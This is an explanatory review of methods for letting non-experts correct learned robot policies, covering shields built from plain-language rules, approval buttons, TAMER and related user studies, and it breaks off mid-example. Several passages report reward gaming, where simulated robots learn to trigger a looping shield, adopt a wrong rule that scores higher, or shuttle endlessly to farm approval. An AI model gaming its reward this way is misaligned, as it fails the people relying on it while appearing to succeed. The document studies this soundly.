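# Correcting learned robot policies from non-expert human feedback: methods, evidence and limits

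## What does it mean for a non-expert to correct a robot policy?

A robot policy is the learned rule that turns what a robot observes into what it does next. Some policies come from reinforcement learning, in which the robot tries actions and its software adjusts the rule towards those that score well. Others come from imitation learning, in which the software fits the rule to recordings of people doing the task. Engineers finish the policy in one place and the robot uses it in another, where it eventually meets a situation it handles badly. The person nearby is seldom a roboticist and may be a cook, a nurse or a warehouse worker.

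Correcting a robot policy means giving the robot a signal meant to change what the policy does. The signal can be as simple as a button press. Researchers who study corrections by non-experts want to know which signals untrained people can give well and whether the robot behaves better afterwards.

### The basic terms

A robot arm might learn to carry a cup of coffee from one end of a desk to the other, but pass it over an open laptop on the way. The laptop's owner would want the arm to keep the coffee away from the laptop.

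The *state* is the situation at a given moment, including where the arm, the cup and the laptop are and whether the gripper is closed. The robot senses it only through its cameras and joint sensors, which may miss something that matters, such as how full the cup is. An *action* is a small command to the motors. *Correct Me if I am Wrong* (Chisari, Welschehold and colleagues, 2022) describes a policy for a seven-jointed arm that produces a new action twenty times a second. Each action is seven numbers, six for how the hand should move and turn and one for the gripper. A trip across the desk therefore takes perhaps a hundred actions, and a path that is "too close to the laptop" results from many small movements that each look harmless.

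The *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state, written π(a|s). Chisari and colleagues use a bell curve whose centre is set by a neural network. Training adjusts the network's *parameters*, the numbers that determine the curve's centre for a given camera image. A correction lasts in the policy only if it changes these numbers.

The *reward* is a score that the robot receives as it works, and the *reward function* is the formula that produces it. The *action value*, written Q, is the total future reward to expect after taking an action a in a state s and following the policy from then on:

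Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average over all possible outcomes, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

A robot can maximise its reward perfectly and still do badly. Suppose the designer awards 10 points when the cup arrives, deducts half a point for every second of travel, and leaves γ at 1. The straight route over the laptop takes four seconds and earns 8 points, while the detour takes six seconds and earns 7. Where the routes split, the action that leads over the laptop has the higher value, so a well-trained robot takes it. The reward function has no term for laptops. If the designer also deducts 5 points for passing over one, the straight route earns only 3 points and a well-trained robot takes the detour.

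Another possible fault would look the same to the owner. The reward function may already penalise moving over the laptop, but the policy may have had too little practice with laptops on the desk. More training would help in that case, but if the reward function lacks the penalty, it would only make the arm move over the keyboard more consistently.

### Correcting, demonstrating, programming

An engineer could measure where the laptop stands and write code that keeps the robot's hand outside a box around it. This requires working with coordinates and a programming language, and if the laptop moves, the engineer must also write code to find it.

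Demonstration requires less technical knowledge but much more labour. A person performs the whole task, usually by steering the arm remotely, and repeats it until there are enough recordings to train on. According to Bıyık's *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, the standard way to specialise a large pretrained robot model takes hundreds of high-quality demonstrations for each task. Correction starts from a policy that already runs. The person watches it work and responds only to the part that goes wrong.

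Demonstrations and corrections also produce different data. A demonstration records the states that a competent person gets into. A robot's own small errors carry it into states the demonstrations don't cover, where it makes further errors. This mismatch is called covariate shift, and *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (Welte and Rayyes, 2025) gives it as a main reason for having people correct a policy while it runs. Chisari and colleagues found some support for this in simulation, where they compared policies trained on 100 perfect demonstrations with policies that started from 10 demonstrations and then ran for 100 attempts under a person's correction. The corrected policies succeeded more often on all four tasks, by 4 percentage points (closing a microwave) to 35 (taking the lid off a saucepan), and their teachers steered for only 14 to 21 percent of the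 steps. Results varied a lot between training runs, especially for the demonstration-only policies, so the larger margins are rough.

Correcting and demonstrating sometimes overlap. Chisari and colleagues load those first 10 demonstrations because an untrained policy moves at random, and a person who has to correct nearly every movement is in effect demonstrating the task. *RoboPocket* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a smartphone system that shows the policy's predicted path over the real scene on the phone's screen. The user records a better motion with a hand-held gripper, and no robot has to be present. The recording has the form of a demonstration, but it works as a correction because the user chooses what to record by looking at where the current policy is about to fail.

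### What a person can signal, and what the signal changes

When the laptop's owner objects, the correction can change the arm's current action, the policy's parameters, the reward function, or a filter (called a shield) between the policy and the motors.

| Signal | What the laptop's owner does | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | States a condition: never carry an open cup above a computer | The filter, which then blocks or replaces any action that breaks the rule |
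| Approval or disapproval | Presses a "bad" button as the cup nears the laptop | The policy's parameters |
| Takeover | Steers the arm around the laptop with a controller, then lets go | The action now; the parameters, if the software trains on the recording; in some systems the reward |
| Directional correction | Tilts a joystick to mean "further left" | The action now; the parameters, if the software trains on the result |
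| Push | Shoves the arm away from the laptop by hand | The action now; the reward function or the parameters, if the software learns from the push |
| Comparison | Watches two routes and picks the one that goes around | The reward function, and the parameters once the robot trains on it |
| Words | Says "keep the coffee away from the laptop" | The action now, the parameters or the reward function, depending on the system |
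| Pointing | Points at the clear stretch of desk | Usually the action now and nothing else |

How long the improvement lasts depends on which of these the correction changes. If only the current action changes, the arm avoids the laptop this time but returns to its old route the next time. New parameters persist, but the same network produces all of the robot's movements, so an adjustment made near the laptop can alter what the arm does elsewhere on the desk. A new reward function has no effect on the policy until the robot trains or plans with it, but then it may carry over to places where nobody gave a correction. A filter works immediately, whatever the policy has learned, but it guards only against what its rule mentions, so an arm that may not pass over computers can still spill coffee on a passport.

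The entries in the table are possibilities, and the software's designer decides which of them are realized. For example, Bıyık describes earlier systems that gave the robot a negative reward every time a person took over, and others that treated the motion before the takeover as a violation of a safety constraint. Both approaches use the fact that the person objected but ignore the path the person then steered, which is the most informative thing the person did.

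Some signals are also harder for people to give than others. Welte and Rayyes point out that people can approve or disapprove without being skilled at the task, as long as they can tell whether it is going well. But disapproval doesn't show the robot what it should have done instead, so the robot has to work that out itself. Comparisons also provide little information, and according to Bıyık, the robot may need more of them than it would have needed demonstrations. The signals that are easiest for beginners to give tend to be the least informative, and much of the research is an attempt to get around this.

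### Who counts as a non-expert

Studies use "non-expert", "novice", "layperson" and "untrained user" interchangeably for different groups of people. Some studies recruit people who know nothing about robots, while others recruit people who are new to a particular interface. Many results described as "human feedback" come from trained operators.

*What you need to know about a learning robot* (2023) uses the strictest definition, under which a lay user has no technical background in robotics or artificial intelligence. *How Do Human Users Teach a Continual Learning Robot in Repeated Interactions?* (2023), a study of 40 students at the University of Waterloo, classes as non-experts the 60 percent who reported no familiarity with robot programming. But 65 percent of the sample studied engineering or computer science, so at least 10 of the 24 non-experts did too, even if all 16 experts came from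 those departments. *InterPReT* (2026), whose participants trained a simulated racing car, instead uses experience of developing AI algorithms, and 29 of the 34 people in the analysis reported minimal or none. That criterion could count someone who has operated industrial robots for ten years as a non-expert.

Being new to an interface is an even weaker criterion for calling someone a non-expert. *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026) compares steering a robot by gestures, guiding its arm by hand, and using a joystick. Of its eight participants, seven had never steered a robot by gestures, but three had already taught one by guiding its arm.

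Trained operators are at the other end. They may be researchers or people who operate robots for a living, like the man in the Los Angeles Times article *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) who can pour coffee for eight hours a day to train humanoid robots. His corrections to the arm with the cup would count as human feedback, but they would show very little about corrections from the laptop's owner.

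Most studies that measure participants' experience ask them to report it themselves. *BlenDAgger* (Smith, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used two scales from 0 to 5. One measured general robotics experience, from none at 0 to professional experience at 5. The other measured experience controlling a robot arm, with 5 meaning that the person did so regularly. The 14 participants averaged 1.3 and 0.5, which describes a group of beginners. The exclusion rule was loose, though. The researchers excluded a fifteenth person for choosing 5 on both scales, so someone who regularly operated robot arms but rated their general robotics experience at 4 could have stayed in.

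Self-ratings can hide differences in experience, since a student who has taken one robotics course and a technician who has taken none may both circle 2. *I Can Tell What I am Doing* (2024) adds a more concrete question about how many hours a person has worked with a real robot. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) includes a quiz to assess expertise. Its 27 participants were all staff or doctoral students at Monash University and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, so even the least experienced came from a research institution.

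Many studies of human-robot interaction don't report how familiar their participants were with computers or robots. *Not Only WEIRD but "Uncanny"?* (2023) reviewed 827 studies and found that only 323 gave any account of this. Of these, 58 included frequent or fairly expert users, and 14 explicitly included novices, infrequent users or people who had never used the technology. Policy correction is a small part of the field the review covers, but there is little reason to think studies of it report familiarity more often.

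Smith and colleagues have evidence that beginners' corrections may not work as well as experts'. They compared the usual method, which gives the person full control during a takeover, with one that blends the person's commands with the policy's own. When two of the authors gave the corrections, blending led to success rates at least 30 percentage points higher on both real-world tasks. With the novices' corrections, blending did better in three of four conditions, and both methods improved the policy less than they had with expert data. Skill is probably part of the reason, but the setups also differed. The authors used a virtual-reality controller over five rounds of correction and retraining, while each novice had a single two-hour session with a SpaceMouse, a knob that the user pushes and twists.

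### The claim that anyone can do it

Companies have begun to sell robots with the promise that ordinary staff can correct them. On 3 August 2026, Reimagine Robotics (2026), founded by former leaders of Google DeepMind's Applied Robotics team, announced robots that "anyone can train and use". The company says workers show the robot a task, watch it try, and correct it on the spot, without a specialist programmer. The trade press reported this as the company's claim, for instance in The Robot Report's *Reimagine Robotics emerges from stealth with robots that ‘learn on the job’* (2026).

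The announcement describes two deployments. At a plastics manufacturer, the company trained robots to tend 3D printers overnight, and the customer's own team then automated further stages such as washing and drying. In a hard-drive recycling project, the company worked with process engineers and says it cut the time to prototype and test a new behaviour from about a day to about ten minutes. The first case is more relevant because people outside the company evidently did some of the training. But Reimagine Robotics does not report the number of workers, their experience, or the success rate before and after their corrections, and process engineers are not representative of "anyone". The announcement cites no user study, and searches under the company's name found press coverage but no study, though they could have missed a paper that its engineers published without naming the product.

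Digitec's *Flourish 1* describes a wheeled household robot with two arms whose owner teaches it chores by smartphone, without programming, in about 30 minutes of demonstrations. That figure comes from the manufacturer, and buyers have not been able to test it because delivery of the first 50 units is planned for December 2026. It also covers only demonstration, not what the owner should do when the robot has learned a chore slightly wrong.

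There is published evidence for a narrower claim. Chisari and colleagues gave 12 people, whom they describe as untrained, five minutes to get used to a gamepad and a simulated arm. By signalling disapproval and taking over control, these people then trained policies that succeeded in 90 to 94 percent of test runs on four short tasks, in roughly 20 minutes each. The result is encouraging for non-expert correction, but it comes from a simulator, where a bad correction breaks nothing, and the paper does not report a measure of how much the 12 already knew about robots. They were also all between 24 and 32 years old, so they do not represent the full range of non-experts.

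## Can non-experts tell why a robot failed and give it a rule that works?

The people who trained Chisari and colleagues' simulated arm only had to notice that it was going wrong and steer it back. Giving a robot a rule is harder because the person has to work out why the robot failed and then state what it should do whenever the same problem comes up. But a good rule can cover every later case without anyone having to watch the robot work.

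*Correct Me If I'm Wrong* (van Waveren, Pek and colleagues, 2022) directly tests whether untrained people can tell why a robot failed and give it a rule that works. It is a different paper from Chisari and colleagues' *Correct Me if I am Wrong*, also published in 2022.

### From a failed action to a retrained policy

The study used a simulated robot trained by reinforcement learning to make a salad, bake a cake and deliver coffee. It failed at each task in a second kitchen where something had changed. Its policy chooses among high-level actions such as "fetch the tomato slice" or "move left". Most people could suggest a better action at this level, which few could do with raw motor commands.

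When the robot detects that an action has failed, it builds a query from the state in which it failed and the actions it had already carried out, using a function that translates both into a form people can read. In the paper's example, the query consists of an overhead drawing of the kitchen, a numbered list of actions, and a short message with the name of the failed action and a question about how to avoid the failure in future. The person answers in ordinary language.

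The non-expert's answer becomes a shield, which restricts the policy's actions. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the technique, describes two kinds. A pre-shield gives the policy a list of permitted actions, while a post-shield lets the policy choose and replaces the choice if it is bad. Van Waveren and colleagues use both kinds in three shields, one for each of three types of failure.

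The first shield *refines an action*. It applies when the robot could still reach its goal by some other action or sequence of actions:

refine(a) = a, if δ(s, a) is in S_desired
refine(a) = c(s, a), otherwise

Here δ(s, a) is the state that action a would lead to from state s. S_desired is the set of all states except the failures, and c(s, a) is the correction the person suggested.

In the salad task, the robot fetched a tomato slice, a lettuce slice and a plate in the first kitchen. The second kitchen has only a whole tomato. The policy still chooses a = fetch⟨tomatoSlice⟩, which leads to a failure state, so δ(s, a) lies outside S_desired and the second line applies. The shield replaces the action with c(s, a), which is fetch⟨tomato⟩ followed by chop⟨tomato⟩. If slices are available, δ(s, a) lies inside S_desired and the shield does not change the action. A single sentence from one person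 therefore applies to any kitchen that has tomatoes but no slices.

The second shield *uses an alternative item*. The action stays the same and only its object changes, from the original item p_o to the alternative p_a:

alt(a⟨p_o⟩) = a⟨p_o⟩, if p_o is in the environment
alt(a⟨p_o⟩) = a⟨p_a⟩, otherwise

In the cake task the second kitchen has no wheat flour, so the shield turns fetch⟨wheatFlour⟩ into fetch⟨almondFlour⟩.

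The third shield *forbids an action*. It is a pre-shield, and it removes every action that leads to an undesired state from the full set of actions A:

A_allowed(s) = {a in A | δ(s, a) is in S_desired}

In the coffee task, the second kitchen has a carpeted tile where the robot gets stuck. If the person tells the robot never to move onto carpet, the policy can no longer choose "right" when the carpet is to the right.

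All three formulas look one action ahead. That is enough for a carpet, because the robot can safely stand next to it. It isn't enough for a delivery drone in a crosswind, an example Könighofer and colleagues use. In some cells, the wind can push the drone into a building whatever it does next. A shield has to rule out those cells too, along with any cell from which the wind can force the drone into one of them. Computing this requires a model of the wind, which a person who answers a query in one sentence does not supply.

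In the last step, the robot retrains in the second kitchen with the shield switched on, and the software keeps any shields from earlier failures. The robot learns by tabular Q-learning, which stores an estimated value for each pair of state and action and adjusts an entry after each step. The robot loses 0.04 points for every step, so it learns to prefer short routes. It loses the same 0.04 points for a refined action, even one that stands for several actions, which matters when the rule is wrong.

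### What 28 people could diagnose and repair

Van Waveren and colleagues recruited 28 people aged 27 to 57 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They rated their programming experience at 1.9 on average, where 1 means none and 2 means beginner. Nine had interacted with a robot before, such as a robot vacuum cleaner, and one had worked with assembly-line robots. This sample is closer to the general public than the student and laboratory samples in many robot studies.

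For each task, the participants explained in their own words why the robot had failed and then wrote a rule to prevent that type of failure. Two of the researchers judged every answer right or wrong, and they agreed with each other on 94 percent of the explanations and 98 percent of the rules.

| Task | Understood the failure | Gave a working rule | Retraining with a correct rule | Retraining without a shield |
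|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad (refine an action) | 79% | 71% | Converged 30% faster | Converged, with more bad outcomes on the way |
| Cake (alternative item) | 71% | 61% | Converged after 104 episodes on average | No reliable success after 500 episodes |
| Coffee (forbid an action) | 82% | 61% | Converged after 24 episodes on average | Never learned the task |

Seventeen of the 28 participants understood all three failures, and two understood none. The paper's discussion gives the average repair rate as 67 percent, but the three figures in the table average 64 percent. The differences between tasks are small with so few participants, since the gap between 71 and 79 percent is only two people.

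People who knew the cause of a failure did not always write a working rule. In the coffee task, 23 people saw that the carpet was the problem, but only 17 wrote a rule that dealt with it. Writing a general rule requires imagining other kitchens, and someone who has seen a single failure may tell the robot only how to get out of that one.

The participants also had a good deal of help. They knew from the first question which action had failed (for instance, it asked why the robot could not fetch the tomato slice), so they only had to find the cause. They had also seen two sample rules in an introduction, one about opening a closed door and one about never leaving Wi-Fi range. According to *Leveraging Non-Experts and Formal Methods to Automatically Correct Robot Failures* (van Waveren, 2022), they were instructed to use words such as "always", "never" and "if". These words match operators in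 temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must hold over time, which makes the answers easier to turn into shields.

The success rates depend partly on how clearly the display shows the robot's problem. In a pilot with 18 other people, a still picture did not make it clear that the robot was stuck on the carpet, so the researchers added an animation before the main study. Researchers have also tested explanations designed to help people diagnose faults.

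### What a correct rule is worth in retraining

For the retraining experiments, the researchers chose rules they had already judged correct. The last two columns of the table therefore show how much a good rule helps, but they are little evidence of what would happen if the robot trained on the first answer it received.

The benefit was largest where the robot could not easily discover the solution with its old policy. In the cake task, the robot without a shield could not reliably bake a cake with almond flour even after 500 practice episodes. In the coffee task, it kept returning to the carpet because the penalty for stepping there was only the usual 0.04 points.

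Part of this gap comes from the set-up. The researchers allowed little random exploration during retraining (a rate of 0.1) because they wanted a repair that didn't need extensive practice. More exploration would probably have helped the unshielded robot find the almond flour eventually, but with more failed attempts. Those matter little in a simulator but can be a serious problem on a real robot.

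An expert could also have repaired the coffee policy by changing the reward function. When the researchers deducted an extra point for each move onto carpet, the robot learned the task, but it needed 25 percent more episodes than with the shield and progressed less steadily. The participants' rule did slightly better than this standard engineering fix. However, the comparison covers only one task and one penalty size, and a different penalty might have narrowed the gap.

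The shield probably has to stay on after retraining. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that a game-playing agent trained with a shield broke the safety rule more often after the shield was removed than an agent that had never had one, because it had never experienced the consequences of the blocked actions. The kitchen robot could have the same problem. If it never tries the carpet during retraining, its table keeps the old value for moving onto that tile, which it learned in a kitchen where the move was harmless. In the 2022 paper, giving blocked actions a negative reward during training cut violations significantly when the shield was very strict. Van Waveren and colleagues do not report a test with the shield removed.

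### What wrong rules did

Most of the wrong answers could not have done damage, because they called for actions the robot does not have. In each of the three tasks, only one wrong answer used available actions, and the researchers built a shield from each of those answers.

In the salad task, the wrong rule was to fetch a plate and then a tomato slice. There was no slice, so the second action failed and triggered the shield, which restarted the same two actions in an endless loop. The wrong rule for the cake had the same flaw because its last step was to fetch wheat flour, which the kitchen did not have.

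In the salad task, retraining made this worse. Setting off the loop counted as one step and ended the episode, so the robot lost 0.04 points instead of the 0.80 it would have lost over twenty steps of unsuccessful exploration. It learned to trigger the shield and stop attempting the task. The researchers could prevent this by attaching a large penalty to the correction, but that requires an expert, which the method was supposed to avoid.

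The wrong rule in the coffee task is more worrying because it appeared to work. It moved the robot one tile down, one right and one up. The first round of moves put the robot back on the carpet, which triggered the shield again, and the second happened to end at the delivery point. Each round counted as a single step, so the robot collected a higher reward than with the correct rule and converged faster. Anyone comparing the two rules by training scores would have kept the wrong one, but in a kitchen with a different floor plan the same moves could take the robot away from its goal.

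Van Waveren and colleagues suggest counting how many times in a row a shield fires to detect the loops. They also suggest testing each new rule in several different kitchens to find rules that work in only one, though this requires building the extra kitchens.

### Filtering the answers

If about a third of the rules are wrong, a robot that relies on strangers needs some way to sort them. The researchers tried a simple one, based on the idea that people who are right tend to use similar words. They turned each answer into a list of word counts, measured how similar every two answers were, and let a clustering algorithm group the ones that were most alike. The similarity measure was the cosine of the angle between two lists u and v:

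similarity(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The similarity score is 1 when two answers use the same words in the same proportions and 0 when they share none. Correct answers had an average similarity of 0.60 to 0.65 to one another, depending on the task, and 0.27 to 0.43 to wrong answers. Wrong answers also had little in common with each other.

The clustering classified 70 of the 84 answers correctly. It accepted 52 of the 55 correct answers and 11 of the 29 wrong ones. (The success rates for the three tasks imply 54 correct answers, so one of the paper's counts is off by one.) A robot that acted on a random accepted answer would still get a bad rule about one time in six (11 of 63), compared with about one in three without the filtering.

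Word counts also miss differences that matter in a rule. They ignore word order, so "fetch the tomato, then chop it" and "chop the tomato, then fetch it" look nearly identical. So do "always move onto the carpet" and "never move onto the carpet", which differ by one word. The method also needs many answers to the same question, which an owner alone at home with a robot can't provide.

Majority voting, which the paper also proposes, has a similar requirement. If five people answer independently and each has a 61 percent chance of being right, as in the cake and coffee tasks, at least three will be right only about 70 percent of the time. Voting might do better in practice, since people who answer wrongly would seldom choose the same wrong answer.

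### Sentences compared with programs, ratings and goals

Researchers still have to translate a written rule into code. Van Waveren and colleagues asked participants to build the rule themselves from visual programming blocks that snap together on the screen, which would have made this step unnecessary. Even people who had written correct sentences struggled with the blocks.

An earlier study from the same group, *Exploring Non-Expert Robot Programming Through Crowdsourcing* (van Waveren, Carter and colleagues, 2021), shows where such programs go wrong. In it, 279 online workers with little programming experience watched a video of 60 or 90 seconds and then programmed a simulated robot. When they only had to put actions in order, 86 percent succeeded at a navigation task and 95 percent at stacking cylinders. The next level required one "if" condition, the basic form of a repair rule, and success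 fell to 21 percent at navigation and 82 percent at stacking.

The difference probably comes from what the workers had to foresee. The cylinder instructions stated the condition, which was to keep only the pink ones. In the navigation task, a cat sometimes blocked the door to the hallway, but the instructions did not mention it. Many people told the robot to enter the hallway first and check for the cat afterwards. Some of them may have expected the robot to watch for the cat while it moved, as a person would, but the program ran one block at a time. Workers had trouble with loops in both tasks, with success rates of 11 and 26 percent among those who saw the shorter video.

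Sentences scored far better than blocks, but the two studies used different standards. A block program had to run without errors, while a sentence was judged by two researchers, who could fill in whatever the writer had left unsaid. Writing rules as sentences therefore leaves some of the difficulty to the person or software that translates them. Later systems use language models for similar work, including turning a sentence into a change to the reward function.

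People can also adjust a shield without working out why the robot failed or stating a rule. In *Human-Feedback Shield Synthesis for Perceived Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marta, Pek and colleagues, 2022), the designer chooses the kind of rule the shield enforces, and people's feedback sets a number in it. For a robot that moves among people, the number is the minimum distance it must keep from them. The software trains policies under the current shield, shows people examples of the resulting behaviour, collects their reactions, updates the number and trains again.

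Pek (2022), in *Correcting learned robot policies with human feedback*, a set of lecture slides, gives the mathematics. The software treats the number, θ, as uncertain and describes it by a bell curve with mean μ_θ and variance σ_θ². Each rating, from "very unsafe" to "very safe", becomes a guess at the right value. After n guesses with average x̄ and variance σ², the new variance and mean are:

new variance = 1 / (n/σ² + 1/σ_θ²)
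new mean = new variance × (μ_θ/σ_θ² + n·x̄/σ²)

The new mean lies between the old setting and the feedback, and it moves further towards the feedback when there are more ratings or when they agree more closely. In one test problem, a simulated moon lander, θ limits the power of the main engine. If the limit is 0.95 with a variance of 0.01, and four guesses average 0.85 with a variance of 0.04, the old setting and the feedback carry equal weight and the limit moves to 0.90.

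The feedback for the lander came from simulated people. The limit settled on the right value even when half of this feedback was random, although it took longer. For the mobile robot, Marta and colleagues ran two user studies and report that the method produced policies that people perceived as safe. However, people can feel comfortable around a robot that is unsafe. The method also suits only faults of degree, such as driving too close, because changing a distance limit would not make a robot chop a tomato.

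A third option is to let people state the goal and leave the rest to reinforcement learning. In *Enabling End Users to Program Robots Using Reinforcement Learning*, Ayalew, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 409 people program a simulated household robot in one of four ways. About two thirds had no programming experience. A program counted as correct only if it worked in every test run.

| What the person specifies | Correct programs |
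|---|---|
| A sequence of steps | 72% |
| If-then rules | 68% |
| Goals only | 60% |
| Goals, plus the states and actions that matter | 51% |

People did worst when they had to specify most of the learning problem. About half of those who got it wrong left out a state or an action that the robot needed. People did better when they specified only goals, which helped when there were many possibilities to cover. If a toy could be in any room, people who wrote goals only had to say where it should end up, and they did better than people who wrote if-then rules.

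Many of the mistakes came from people not knowing what the robot could observe. This robot sensed only the room it was in and remembered nothing about the others, so it could confirm that the kitchen was free of toys only while it was in the kitchen. A fifth of the incorrect goal programs contained a goal that made sense to the person but contradicted what the robot could observe.

The if-then rules are the closest match to van Waveren and colleagues' shields, and about a third of the people who made mistakes with them wrote conflicting rules. Such conflicts could become a problem for a robot that collects a new shield after every failure, possibly from a different person each time. The kitchen experiments tested one repair at a time, so they can't show how often shields would conflict.

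### Towards a physical robot

In their kitchen simulator, Van Waveren and colleagues assume that the robot notices every failure, knows about every object in the room, and succeeds at any feasible action. A real robot may drop the tomato without noticing, or send a query about missing flour when the flour is behind a cupboard door. In both cases the person would receive a misleading description of the problem, and a sensible answer to it could produce a useless rule.

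Tabular Q-learning would also have to be replaced, because a table can't hold an entry for every possible camera image. This may be the easier obstacle, since Könighofer and colleagues report that some common methods for training neural networks already have versions that accept a list of forbidden actions. They also point out that a shield's guarantees are only as good as its model of the world. Software can now generate some of these models. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a program that builds one from a simulated grid world and computes a shield from it, but the user still has to state the safety property. The program also relies on a simulator that already contains everything that can happen, and a home robot would not have one.

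Van Waveren planned a test in which a robot arm would set a dinner table. The researchers would block the space to the left of the plate, and people online would have to amend the rule about where the fork goes. It is unclear whether the test took place. Later related work has turned to other questions. *Increasing perceived safety in motion planning for human-drone interaction* (van Waveren, Rudling and colleagues, 2023) is about how safe drones seem to people, and *What is behind the curtain?* (Angelopoulos, Mangiacapra and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield built from people's preferences to make a robot's behaviour easier to understand.

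The two halves of the idea exist separately for physical robots. Ayalew and colleagues cite a study in which most participants wrote working if-then rules for the humanoid robot Pepper on their first try, though those rules did not repair a learned policy. In *SHIELD* (2025), a safety filter adjusted the walking commands of a Unitree G1 humanoid so that it passed obstacles and people without touching them. The researchers set the safety margin themselves, at 38 centimetres from the robot's centre of mass.

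## How does approval or disapproval change a policy?

Pressing a "good" or "bad" button is easier than writing a rule, so it is an obvious way for beginners to correct a robot. The hard part is turning each press, which the software receives as a number such as +1 or −1, into a change in the policy.

Suppose a robot arm carrying coffee swings wide of a laptop and the arm's owner presses "good". The software could treat the press as a reward to maximize, or use it to predict what the owner will approve of next. It could also treat the press as a sign that the arm is doing better than usual, or as evidence that this was the right action. Each interpretation can produce a different policy from the same presses, and some fit the way people teach better than others.

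### Approval as reward

The simplest approach is to use the person's button presses as the reward in ordinary reinforcement learning, in place of a programmed reward. This can fail even if the person never presses the wrong button.

Say the arm needs three steps to bring the cup across the desk. The owner presses "good" for each step forward, which earns 1, and does nothing for a step back, which earns 0. The task ends when the cup arrives, and the discount γ is 0.9. Finishing in three steps earns

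1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71

and stepping forward and back for ever earns

1 + 0 + 0.81 + 0 + 0.66 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.81) = 5.26

A robot that maximises this reward never delivers the coffee. One step from the end, finishing earns 1, while moving back and forth instead is worth 4.74. The robot would finish only if the discount factor γ were below about 0.62 or if the owner punished the backward steps. At −1 for each step back, moving back and forth is worth only 0.53.

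People seldom balance approval and disapproval. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) examined records of 46 people who had trained programs to play Tetris or to drive a simulated car up a hill. Forty-five gave more approval than disapproval, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose programs could not clear ten lines a game gave more approval than disapproval. This can create loops of behavior that earn more approval than disapproval each time the program repeats them, which Knox and Stone call "positive circuits".

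Knox and Stone then had 42 people on Mechanical Turk train a simulated robot to find water in a small grid world, with γ set at 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. The robot did worse as γ rose. Compared with γ = 0, the drop was statistically significant at 0.9 but not at 0.7, though each group had only seven to ten people. They report that 86.6 percent of trainers created positive circuits. Some trainers seem to have adapted. When γ was 0.99 or 1, most gave more disapproval than approval, and one trainer in the 0.9 group wrote that only the punishment key worked.

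Earlier systems mostly avoided the problem by using a low γ, often between 0.7 and 0.9, whereas γ is rarely below 0.9 when the reward comes from a program. A low γ makes more work for the teacher. A robot that maximises only the next bit of approval can't plan towards a distant goal, so the teacher has to judge its behaviour at every stage.

Another solution is to remove the end of the task. The coffee arm would then earn 1 at every step, for a total of 10, which is more than it would earn by shuttling. When the researchers sent the simulated robot back to the start after each success and let reward keep accumulating, it did well at every γ below 1. A high γ also helped the robot learn where the goal was instead of just the steps that led there, so it coped better when the grid changed. But the grid had only 30 cells, and the software could update all of them about forty times between moves.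 When the software mostly updated cells near the robot, as common methods do in larger problems, performance fell again, apparently because people gave so much approval.

### Predicting what the person will approve of

A robot can avoid these loops by never adding up future approval. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) had already introduced a method that works this way, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). TAMER learns a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts how much the person would approve of action a in state s, and the robot takes the action with the highest prediction. For the coffee arm, Ĥ would be 1 for a step forward and 0 for a step back, so the arm would go forward and finish. The method assumes that a person who approves of an action has already considered where it leads.

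People take time to react, so in a fast task the press may come several actions late. TAMER spreads each press over the recent actions according to how likely each one was to be the target. In the hill-driving task, the car took a new action every 0.15 seconds, and the delay between the target and the press was modeled as 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, with every value in that range equally likely. If the press comes just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, the one before it gets 25 percent, and the two before that get 37.5 percent each.

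The software then compares the press with its prediction:

error = h − Σ cₜ Ĥ(sₜ, aₜ)
w ← w + α · error · Σ cₜ fₜ

Here h is the value of the press, and cₜ is the share of credit given to the action at time t. The numbers fₜ describe the state and action at that time, the weights w turn them into a prediction, and α sets the size of the adjustment. If a press is worth 1 and the software predicted 0.4, the error is 0.6, and the predictions for the credited actions go up. If nobody presses anything, the weights stay the same, because the person may have stopped paying attention.

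Nine people trained Tetris programs and 19 trained the car. At least a quarter of the trainers in each task could not program. After two practice runs, the Tetris trainers had their programs clearing about 66 lines a game by the third game. One earlier method that learned from the game's own score needed about 120 games to reach 50 lines. Other programs cleared hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games, so human approval produced faster early learning but not the best final play. In the driving task, the four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other 15. This result is encouraging, but four people is a very small sample, and both tasks were games on a screen.

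### Approval compared with what the robot usually does

Because of TAMER's error term, approval can make an action look worse. If many quick presses have raised the prediction to 3, a single press worth 1 gives an error of −2. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, produced this effect on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. They used many rapid approvals to train it to stay still when a pink ball was in view, then trained it to drive forward when a cylinder was. With both objects in view, it correctly stayed still. After one more approval for staying still, it drove forward.

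"Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback" argues that people don't score actions on a fixed scale. To test this, the researchers asked people on Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing some green cells. They told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and it behaved that way for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the same mediocre route, which avoided the green cells but was longer than necessary. On a scale from −50 to 50, people gave its first step an average of 9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. The paper does not state how many people took part.

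The same step in the same place therefore earned approval or punishment depending on the dog's record. This undermines TAMER, which treats a person's feedback as a property of the state and action alone. MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that feedback is closer to the *advantage*, which measures how much better an action is than what the policy does on average:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the average of the action values in state s, weighted by how often the policy takes each action. In the coffee example, once the reward function penalised moving over the laptop, the straight route had a value of 3 and the detour 7. Suppose there is also a route over the corner of the laptop, with a value of 5, which the arm hardly ever takes.

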